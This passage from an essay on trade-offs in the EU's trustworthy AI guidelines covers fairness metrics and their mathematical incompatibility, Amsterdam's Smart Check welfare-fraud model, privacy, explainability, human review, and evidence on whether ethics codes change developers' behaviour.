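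In group A, the tool catches 40 of the 50 fraudsters. If 80% of the people it flags are fraudsters, it must have flagged 50 people, 10 of them innocent. In group B, it catches 16 of the 20 fraudsters and flags 20 people, 4 of them innocent. The tool therefore flags 10 of the 50 innocent people in group A (20%) and 4 of the 80 in group B (5%).

This gap follows from an identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

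FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has committed fraud. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have committed fraud. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fraudsters the tool flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent people it flags.

The identity comes from counting the wrongly flagged people in two ways. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR · p · N fraudsters. There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so the tool flags TPR · p · N · (1−PPV)/PPV innocent people. That number is also FPR · (1−p) · N. Setting these equal and dividing by (1−p) · N gives the formula. The false positive rate is therefore 1 · 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 · 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

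If a tool has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in both groups, any gap between their false positive rates comes only from a difference in base rates. A useful tool can avoid this gap only if the base rates are equal or if it never flags an innocent person.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that its error rates were unequal for black and white defendants, as *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that it was fair by other measures, including equal PPV. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. With those base rates, and with equal PPV and TPR, the identity makes the false positive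 rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The city could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else.

| Option | Group | Fraudsters caught | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool as built | A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% |
| Tool as built | B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 (5%) | 80% |
| Flag more innocent people in B | B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 50% |
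| Flag fewer people in A, with 80% of flags still right | A | 10 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 (5%) | 80% |
| Require stronger evidence in A | A | 25 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 (5%) | 91% |

Flagging more people in group B harms 12 innocent people and helps nobody. Flagging fewer people in group A spares an average of 7.5 innocent people, but the tool misses 30 more fraudsters if 80% of the flags must still be right. The last row is more realistic, because a stricter cut-off would probably remove the weakest cases first. The figure of 25 is invented. On that assumption, the tool misses half the fraud in group A, and a flag there becomes stronger evidence of fraud than a flag in group B.

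An innocent person in group A can complain that her risk of being investigated is four times as high because of what other people in her group did. The city can reply that it applied the same standard of evidence to everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) supports the city on this point, arguing against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that worse predictions can lower a group's false positive rate. If the tool had no information about the people in group A, it would give each of them a 50% risk of fraud. A city that investigates only people with a risk above 60% would then flag nobody in group A, and the group's false positive rate would be zero.

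These arguments show that an unequal false positive rate doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, but the innocent woman's complaint may still be important. The city could reduce the harm without changing the tool, for example by asking for one missing document before it sends an inspector to her home.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. Developers can still achieve approximate fairness, but less of it as the base rates move apart. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to rewards and penalties, a city could in theory equalize the two fraud rates and then have both equal error rates and equal PPV. But if honesty is generally harder for one group, perhaps because its members have more trouble completing the forms, the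 city would need to set different rewards or penalties for each group. Many people would consider that less fair than the original gap.

### What Amsterdam chose

The Guidelines require developers to avoid unfair bias but do not specify whether to equalise PPV or false positive rates. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), the final version of the checklist, addresses the choice of definition more directly. It includes the question "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" Other questions are whether the organisation consulted the affected communities about the correct definition, and whether it uses metrics to test the definition it applied. An organisation could answer yes to all of these questions with any of the options in the table.

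Amsterdam did most of what the checklist suggests when it built Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications for investigation. Its designers left out gender and nationality, and the city tested for bias and consulted experts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four measures.

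| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants who deserved no investigation but got flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were labelled as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. But the labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective. If caseworkers had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the gap between these rates reflected that bias, and a model with equal positive predictive value for both groups would have preserved it.

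The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose had not. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

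Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this by calling it mathematically guaranteed. The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a better model can narrow several gaps together. A perfect model would have flagged 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants, a smaller gap than the actual model produced, and none of them wrongly. Amsterdam did face a conflict between measures, but its model was also far from the best achievable trade-off between them.

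In the summer of 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but found hardly any more problems per investigation than caseworkers did. The city shelved it that November.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but wanted the whole experiment stopped. The council argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. It had consulted the people affected, as the checklist suggests, but the checklist does not require an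 organisation to accept their answer.

Other attempts to correct bias have also had mixed results. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. Across eight evaluations, from bail data to student grades, it reduced the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases that had been nearly fair. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data, so they may reflect poor measurement more than a flaw in the method. Four nearly fair cases are too few for a general rule, but they are a good reason to check whether a system has a problem before correcting it, and to check again afterwards.

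### Privacy against fairness

Never collecting data on sex or ethnicity can protect privacy, but it does not prevent discrimination. The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, although nationality was not among its 15 variables. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) explains that other variables act as proxies. In credit scoring, for example, a postcode, job history and spending habits can together reveal much the same information as ethnicity.

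Danesi and colleagues conclude that developers should keep all relevant variables, including sensitive ones, when they first train a model. Danesi works for the bank UniCredit, and banks have an interest in keeping more data. The argument for keeping sensitive data is strongest when the data is used to test a model for bias. A city that knows applicants' nationalities can check whether its model treats them differently, without using nationality as an input to the model.

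Even testing for bias requires the city to hold data that it has privacy reasons not to collect. Ramadan and colleagues call this a legal conundrum, because EU law requires bias audits of high-risk systems while the GDPR prohibits most processing of sensitive data. The AI Act permits some such processing to detect bias, under conditions that legislators have since revisited.

Amsterdam and the journalists partly solved the problem. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and shared only totals for eight demographic groupings, not applicants' records. This method protects privacy but makes the audit somewhat less reliable, because the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

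Fairness measures for small groups vary so much by chance that auditors raise false alarms and also miss real bias (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). If a test includes only ten innocent people from a minority, one wrongful flag gives a false positive rate of 10%, and a second doubles it. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adjust to a group's size and show when there is too little data to support a conclusion. Collecting more data on the minority would help, but its members would then have to give up more privacy than everyone else to get the same protection from bias.

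Privacy-protecting training has a similar effect. Differential privacy, a common technique, adds random noise so that the result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when developers add this noise uniformly, it obscures the patterns of underrepresented groups first.

Adding noise to data to protect privacy distorts results more for small groups than for large ones. As a simplified example, suppose a hospital adds or subtracts up to 5 from each side-effect count it publishes. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients in a large group had a side effect, the published rate will be between 9.95% and 10.05%. If 5 of 50 patients in a small group had it, the true rate is also 10%, but the published rate could be anything from 0% to 20%. The same problem affects models trained on noisy data, which may work well for the majority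 and badly for the minority. Members of the small group may also be the easiest to identify and therefore need the noise most.

### Explanation against accuracy

The Guidelines warn that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and vice versa. Official and academic documents still repeat this. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it as an example of a trade-off, but says only that it can sometimes happen. Binkyte and colleagues give the usual reason, that complex models perform well by combining many weak correlations that people can't follow.

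Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and the number of previous offences, she wrote, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of her examples was a short list of if-then rules, based on age, sex and criminal history, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also objected to opaque models that come with a separate explanation, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, and one that didn't would sometimes mislead people.

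Part of her reasoning resembles the argument for searching more widely for fair models. If many models are about equally accurate on a problem, some of them are probably simple enough to understand, but a developer has to look for them.

Narla's results give her some support. Besides testing corrections for bias, Narla compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, with two methods that combine many decision trees. No method was best across all eight evaluations, but Narla left all three at their default settings, and careful tuning might have helped the more complex methods.

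Amsterdam also used an interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine, which shows officials how each of the 15 variables affects a score. The model performed badly in the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off for flagging people was too low. The city had trained the model on files, more than half of which deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A more opaque model trained on the same files could have had the same problem.

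The pilot also shows a limit of explanations. Officials could see exactly how Smart Check calculated each score, but they discovered the bias only by comparing outcomes across groups. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that explanation tools can contribute to "fairwashing" by wrongly indicating that a biased model is unbiased.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images, sound and text, where an individual pixel or word means little. A short list of rules cannot replace a large language model. But many of the systems that most worry the expert group use a table of facts about people to score them for loans, benefits or parole. A developer who says that making such a system explainable would reduce its accuracy should first have to show that a simple model did worse.

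### Causal models as a way out

Binkyte and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts have a common source, which is that each value requires a system's behaviour to stay the same when something else changes. They call this property invariance. For fairness, the output should not change with a person's sex or ethnicity. For privacy, the model should hardly change if one person's data are removed from the training set. For robustness, performance should stay similar when the system is used in another hospital. For explainability, the output should not change with irrelevant details and should change predictably with relevant ones.

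A model can score higher on the usual accuracy measures by using any pattern that helps predict the data, including patterns that break these requirements. If a developer suppresses every pattern connected with age, the model becomes fairer by one measure but loses useful medical information. Binkyte and colleagues recommend working out which factors cause which and blocking only the objectionable causal paths.

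They tested this on invented data about whether patients return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. In their scenario, age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason to predict a return, and type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. The data also includes quirks in how each hospital keeps its records, which help with prediction at familiar hospitals but fail at new ones.

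A standard fairness method made predictions independent of age, but it also weakened the legitimate link between age and the predictions through laboratory results, and greatly reduced accuracy. Adding noise to every variable also reduced accuracy and happened to make the predictions fairer, but an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance type. A causal model that used only the legitimate factors did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method needed less causal knowledge but was trained on data from several hospitals. It came second overall and did better than the causal model at a new hospital.

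The result is less impressive than it sounds. Binkyte and colleagues measured explainability as the share of the prediction that came from causally justified factors, so a model restricted to those factors was bound to score best. They measured fairness and privacy by how far the model relied on or revealed the type of insurance, which the causal model had dropped. They also wrote the causes into the data, whereas a real hospital would have to discover them and could easily get them wrong. They present the simulation as a stylised proof of concept. It shows that conflicts can ease when developers know the causes, but it does not show how often developers know them.

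Causal knowledge also doesn't remove the main value judgement. Somebody had to decide that laboratory results were a fair reason to treat older patients differently and that insurance was not. Binkyte and colleagues accept this, and note that people may consider it unfair to rely on a factor even when it is a real cause. The identity in the fraud example also still applies, because it holds for any tool. A causal model might, however, help the city find out why the fraud rates differ. If the cause is that one group has to fill in more confusing forms, for example, the city could simplify them.

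### Human review against performance

The first of the expert group's seven requirements includes human oversight, but a human reviewer can make a system's decisions worse. Suppose a tool decides 90 of 100 cases correctly. A reviewer checks all of them and corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes, but also overturns 9 of the 90 correct decisions, leaving only 86 correct. The reviewer's job gets harder as the tool improves. If the tool decides 98 cases correctly and the reviewer corrects one of the two mistakes, overturning two correct decisions is enough to make the results worse overall.

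*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports lab studies in which explanations of fairness led to fairer parole decisions than ordinary AI assistance did. This suggests that reviewers do better when they receive information about the problem they are supposed to catch. But fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and a parole board would still have to choose which measure of fairness to use.

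*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people's predictions of reoffending in laboratory studies sometimes match those of algorithms in accuracy and fairness, and sometimes fall short. Some of the better human results came from experiments in which participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback, and people did considerably worse in studies without it.

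Evidence from real courts is less favourable to judges. The review discusses a 2018 comparison of judges' pretrial release decisions with an algorithm's predictions, in which judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than they did, probably because it applied their usual standards more consistently. A reviewer who overrules a tool may introduce the same inconsistency.

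Seeing the tool's answer can also impair a reviewer's judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants a defendant's file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap, because people anchored on the number. Green and Chen did not test whether human review improves an algorithm's results, but both experiments cast doubt on reviewers' independence from the system they are checking.

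The briefing for the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stated that people cannot increase the accuracy of AI systems, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support. Reviewers can improve a decision when they have information the tool lacks, such as that an applicant was in hospital when she missed a deadline. But the experiments do show that adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions, so an organisation should test its reviewers as well as its tool.

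Human review has purposes besides accuracy, and Teodorescu and colleagues mention dignity, legitimacy and accountability. A person who loses her benefits may reasonably want somebody to answer for the decision, even if a machine makes slightly fewer mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for that kind of responsibility: the system has to respond to the reasons of the people in charge, and its behaviour has to be traceable to someone who understood it and could have influenced it. Neither condition is met when a clerk approves hundreds of flags a day without time to read the files, so the organisation pays for a review that does not provide accountability.

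Organisations can reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only some of the cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, tested one model on one document-classification task and found that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer. If a city sends its staff only the cases in which the tool reports low confidence, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The experiment did not include reviewers' own decisions, so it does not show how well they judge the cases they see.

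People can also supervise a system by checking its overall results instead of its individual decisions. Amsterdam needed this kind of oversight because its model wrongly flagged women more often than men, which a caseworker reading one file at a time could not have noticed. The city discovered the problem by comparing results across groups, after it had used the model to screen real applicants for three months.

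## Whether the guidelines shape developers' choices

Amsterdam's officials tested their welfare model for bias, consulted the people it would affect and shelved it when the pilot went badly, much as the expert group would have wanted. But the Guidelines may not have been the reason. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud some years earlier, so the city already had cause to be careful. A guideline shapes a choice only if developers would have chosen differently without it. Many critics think guidelines rarely have this effect, because their principles are too abstract to guide decisions and nobody faces consequences for ignoring them.

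### Agreement on words

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich published a survey of 84 AI ethics documents. No principle appeared in all of them, though 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice or fairness, and 60 avoiding harm. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were largely missing, except through international organisations.

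Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns against celebrating this sort of consensus. He calls fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas that reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. The conflict stays hidden until someone applies the concept. ProPublica and Northpointe, for example, could both have signed a promise to make risk scores fair without realizing that they had different measures in mind.

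In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI ethics principles meaningless. One of his examples is sustainability, which oil and gas companies also invoke when they use AI. Other writers had worried that companies would choose whichever guidelines were most convenient. Munn thinks companies don't need to, because they can define "justice" or "beneficence" to fit a product they have already designed.

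In 2026 Raphael Max proposed a test based on this complaint. He argues that a normative concept is useful only if it is definite enough to support criticism, so it must specify what would satisfy it and what would not. He says it must also address trade-offs instead of implying that people can have every value in full at once.

Some demands in the Guidelines are specific enough to show when a company has failed them. A company whose chatbot poses as a human employee has plainly failed the demand that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It is much harder to show that a company has failed the demand to avoid unfair bias, because the company can usually point to some measure by which its system is fair. The Guidelines also address trade-offs and instruct companies to document them, but a company can follow that instruction even if the reasons for its choices are poor.

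Max's second claim is that even a clear norm is incomplete if its drafters treat implementation as an afterthought. Norms for AI rely on assumptions about what is feasible, what organisations have an incentive to do, what they can measure and how people will react. If nobody states these assumptions, he argues, the guidance becomes aspirational and can even be irresponsible. For example, a hospital that trusts human reviewers to catch every mistake might drop other checks and leave patients worse off.

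### What doctors have and developers lack

The expert group's principles derive from medical ethics, where principles seem to influence practice. Mittelstadt doubts that they will work as well in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

The first difference is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors and their patients both want the patient to get better, even when doctors disagree about treatments, and the law gives doctors fiduciary duties to put the patient's interests first. By contrast, a bank that buys credit-scoring software wants different things from the applicants the software scores, and the developer's employer answers mainly to shareholders. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI become a competition between interests, whereas in medicine they are closer to a joint effort.

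Hospitals also have budgets, and private companies develop many therapies. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. This is fair, but it suggests that much of what he credits to the common aim is due to regulation.

The second is a professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, published in 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to do patients good. The association has since given more weight to patients' own choices. Some of medicine's most important rules came after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared tradition. They may also never see the effects of their decisions, whereas a surgeon usually learns what happened to the patient.

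Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into practice. Doctors usually follow hospital policies, precedents and ethics committee decisions that already incorporate principles such as beneficence, and seldom reason directly from the principles themselves. Researchers have proposed similar methods for technology, but Mittelstadt notes that they have mostly tried these methods in universities. Developers can use them to consider values and involve affected people during design, but can't use them to determine how far the finished product reflects a particular value.

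The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patients can sue. Most software developers don't need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can keep working.

Two of these four gaps could close over the next few decades if AI developers build up a tradition and tested methods, as doctors did. The other two need law, or at least employers who enforce rules on themselves, because time alone won't make a bank's interests match those of the applicants it rejects or give the ACM the power to stop anyone from working. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Writing before the Commission proposed the AI Act, he said that AI ethics could count as a success if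 it led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes.

Munn makes the related complaint that the principles are isolated, meaning that developers encounter them in companies and degree courses that otherwise ignore ethics. He cites a survey of 12 Australian university curricula, which found that they covered professional conduct but not the wider effects of technology on society. He also calls the principles toothless, meaning that breaking them has no consequences. For example, Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI projects against the company's principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

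Munn concludes that principles are useless, and also dangerous because they take money and experts away from better work. He gives no figures for this, and the better work often depends on principles too. For example, he praises model cards, short documents that report how well a model performs under different conditions and for different groups of people. But a developer filling one in has to choose which groups to compare, and the usual reason for comparing women with men is a principle of non-discrimination.

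### What abstraction is good for

Defenders of principles can reply that people must agree on general principles before they can agree on details. The 52 members of the expert group would hardly have agreed on a fairness metric. In their paper on trade-offs, Sanderson and colleagues summarise Elizabeth Seger's argument that principles give developers a common vocabulary and a starting point for discussing a particular system. Principles may also gradually change what a profession considers normal.

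Mittelstadt argues convincingly that agreement on a principle does not justify the more specific rules people later derive from it. Suppose every bank, regulator and customer agrees that lending should be fair, and one bank then decides to equalise positive predictive value between men and women. Their agreement does not favour this measure over equal false positive rates, so the bank needs a separate argument for it.

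The defence still has some force, because a shared word helps people see what to argue about. A rejected applicant can remind the bank that it promised fairness and ask which measure it chose and why, though the bank may not have to answer. She would have less to hold it to if it had promised only to follow the law.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, offers a different defence. He distinguishes kinds of AI ethics by their goals and the expertise they need, and argues that some critics fault one kind for not achieving the goals of another. He illustrates this with the capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. This approach can serve all the goals. For example, a philosopher might use it to ask whether automated welfare checks are compatible with a decent life, and it would be unreasonable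 to criticise her for not telling engineers how to write the code.

Munn's criticism applies to the Guidelines because the expert group wrote them for practitioners, with the stated purpose of guiding developers. Much academic work has no such purpose, so the criticism does not apply to it.

Others question whether developers should want clear rules at all. Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise people who demand actionable ethical rules to speed up adoption or create trust. They think such demands tend to reduce ethics to another adjustment of the technical implementation. This is a real danger with fairness, since a developer could equalise one error rate across groups and give the subject no further thought. But a developer with a deadline will choose some rule anyway, and without guidance it is likely to be the software library's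 default.

### What developers do when they have a code

In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to test whether ethics guidelines affect behaviour. The participants read 11 short scenarios about ethical decisions in software and said what they would do. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics. Munn reports that this group's answers did not differ discernibly from those of a control group.

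The experiment measured answers to stories, not decisions at work, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Some participants may also have given the proper answer without the code, leaving it nothing to improve. But participants had just been told to think about the code, and no manager was pressing them to finish. If it made no visible difference under these favourable conditions, it is unlikely to make a large one when a product is late.

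Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier research, on codes and professional behaviour in general. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. This suggests that the same principles can fail in one company and work in another, which counts against Munn's description of them as "useless".

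Munn's other main evidence comes from interviews that Ville Vakkuri and colleagues conducted at five companies that develop AI. All the interviewees said ethics was important, but all said no when asked whether they took it into account in development. Five companies is a very small sample, and the answers may depend on the word "ethics", because a developer who encrypts customers' data may think of that as security or legal compliance.

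A larger set of interviews suggests that this often happens. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. They first sent each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles, then asked about the three or four most relevant to the participant's work.

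| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental well-being | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

The low numbers don't necessarily reflect indifference, because some participants worked on systems that make no decisions about people. One of them could not see what fairness would mean for such a system.

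The participants knew about trade-offs from experience. One described choosing a model people could understand over one that performed slightly better. Another said balancing privacy and usefulness was a constant challenge for the team. A third explained that in medicine, developers may have to limit their data to one ethnic group to get a working system, which makes the system more reliable but less fair.

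But their reasons for respecting a value often had little to do with the principles. One participant described genetics software that splits each genome across several machines. This helps protect privacy, but the developers did it because it was faster. Another participant's team chose data without privacy concerns because sensitive data was so difficult to work with. Data owners restricted access, sometimes so tightly that a project could not go ahead, and research ethics committees set requirements for handling sensitive data. On transparency, one participant said teams often don't publish their source code because preparing it costs money and releasing it usually lowers its commercial value.

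The interviews fit the finding that enforced rules change behaviour, because an ethics committee or a data owner can stop a project, unlike a voluntary principle. They can't show what the principles themselves added, since every participant had just read the principles and nobody observed the work. CSIRO is also a public research body with an ethics committee, which many companies don't have.

The interviews also suggest that developers can achieve only so much by following the guidelines. One participant built a system that made recommendations using criteria agreed with the client, but the client ignored the recommendations and decided on other grounds. Participants disagreed about who is responsible for such outcomes. One thought that the creators of a technology are as responsible as the people who decide how to use it, while another said that developers can't control whether a system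 still works in ten years. The expert group partly addresses this by giving deployers their own duties.

*AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more people, but in less depth. It analysed 99 questionnaires from AI practitioners and lawmakers, a group that included practising lawyers, in 20 countries. In contrast to Vakkuri's interviewees, 77% said that their organisation considers ethics in its AI processes or develops policies for AI projects. That is easy to claim, and the researchers found participants through industry contacts, law forums and social media, so people interested in ethics were probably more likely to reply.

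However, most respondents also saw obstacles. About 82% agreed that people lack knowledge of ethics, 70% that there are no legal frameworks, and 69% that there are too few monitoring bodies. Many practitioners thus share Mittelstadt's view that principles need some authority behind them. Respondents also rated "conflict in practice" as a major or catastrophic problem for several principles, including privacy (74%) and explainability (79%). Khan and colleagues use this phrase for both clashes between principles and disagreements between people, so the figures don't show how often developers face trade-offs.

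They also report that lawmakers care more about fairness than practitioners do, based on its rank (fifth among lawmakers, seventh among practitioners), but their data don't support this. Of the 52 practitioners in the comparison, 39 endorsed fairness (75%), compared with 21 of the 29 lawmakers (72%). Fairness ranked lower among practitioners only because they endorsed most of the other principles even more often.

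In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) tried to make ethical guidance less abstract. They built a free online tool that sorts the guidance by stage of development, from design to monitoring, with a section for self-driving cars. In January 2024 they sent a survey to 40 companies in that industry and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents could relate to the tool but still found its language too general, and asked for precise instructions and examples. They also reported that ethics tends to come up late in product development.

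Nine people can't represent an industry, and those who answer a survey about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If even they find a tool written for their own industry too general, they are unlikely to be satisfied with a text written for every industry. The late timing also matters because the expert group wants developers to consider the requirements from the start. A team that first thinks about explainability after training an opaque model may have to start again.

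### Five ways to settle a trade-off

Developers who take the principles seriously still need a method for choosing between them. Sanderson and colleagues compare five methods and show how each can go wrong, using the example of a bank that identifies customers by voice and could improve accuracy by adding pictures of their faces or using a more complex model.

The crudest method is to let one value override the others. If the bank picks accuracy, it adds the pictures and the complex model without considering what customers lose. This is quick, but nobody assesses the risks and benefits, and the chosen value may just be the one that costs least to implement. Sanderson and colleagues associate this method with ethics washing. They also note that influential machine learning research emphasises performance above nearly everything else, so a team that makes no conscious choice probably uses this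 method by default.

Another method starts from risks. The bank estimates how likely criminals are to impersonate its customers and how much it would lose. It then gives up enough privacy to reduce that risk and adds safeguards for the pictures. But the team may overlook a danger or misjudge how likely it is, and safeguards can't always make up for the loss of privacy. Encryption, for example, doesn't help a customer who objects to the bank having a picture of her face at all. Teams also tend to apply this method late in the design, so they treat privacy as something to repair.

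Engineers can avoid the late start by mapping their options before they build anything. They list the possible models and types of data and mark which values each one helps or harms. The bank has two models and two types of data, so it can easily compare all four combinations. With five models, four types of data and six values, it would have 20 combinations and up to 54 links to assess. Even a readable map only shows the trade-offs, and the bank still has to choose between them.

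Scoring appears to solve this, because developers can choose the option with the highest total. In this invented example, the bank scores two models from 0 to 1 on each value.

| Model | Accuracy | Explainability | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% of the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Simple | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The simple model wins with equal weights and loses if accuracy gets 70% of the weight. Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the bank divides up its list. If the bank lists accuracy for old and new customers separately, and each model scores the same on both, each of the three items gets a third of the weight. The complex model then wins by 0.73 to 0.70, even though neither model has changed.

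The fifth method is principlism, which demands the best reasons of the five but can still lead two careful teams to different decisions.

Sanderson and colleagues think that no single method suits every organisation. They propose that teams look for tensions at the start, set priorities with whichever methods fit, and document their reasons. If teams share these documents, developers could over time have something like the precedents doctors have. Sanderson and colleagues do not settle who should set the priorities. They warn that the decision can depend on the preferences of individual team members if the organisation has no policy. A policy would leave the decision to the managers who write it, some of whom may follow it too rigidly.

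### Choices made before the developer starts

Many developers work only from guidance that others have derived from the principles. Defence organisations, for example, have begun to publish instructions for implementing their AI principles. In a 2024 article, Alexander Blanchard, Christopher Thomas and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that these organisations have neglected the question of which ethical requirements the instructions should contain. Answering it involves further value judgements, such as the expert group's decision to let organisations assess themselves.

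Blanchard and his co-authors identify five choices that each involve a trade-off: how to divide a system's life cycle, which stakeholders to involve, what accountability is supposed to achieve, what audits to require, and how to make the system transparent and its decisions traceable.

Suppose an army wants software to pick out military vehicles in drone footage. If the guidance treats delivery as the end of development, nobody has to test the software again when the army moves from desert to forest. Adding a development stage for every new environment would be safer but would slow the army down. Consulting only officers and engineers keeps the software secret, but leaves out anyone who might speak for the civilians whose lorries the software could mistake for military ones.

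The army also has to decide what it wants from accountability. If the main aim is to punish whoever caused an error, operators may hide their mistakes, and if it is to learn from errors, victims may feel that nobody has answered for the harm. Outside auditors are more independent than the army's own, but may not have clearance to see everything. Detailed records help investigators work out why the software marked a lorry as a target, but an enemy who steals them could learn how to disguise its vehicles.

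An engineer reading the guidance may see only an instruction to keep certain records for 30 days. The instruction looks technical, but someone has already weighed the interests of investigators against the risk of a leak. The engineer can follow it without knowing about that trade-off.

Blanchard and his co-authors make initial recommendations for handling these trade-offs and stress the importance of an institutional culture that supports ethics. Their emphasis on culture agrees with the meta-analysis on codes, though such a culture is harder to create than a document.

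## How the guidelines' values entered EU law

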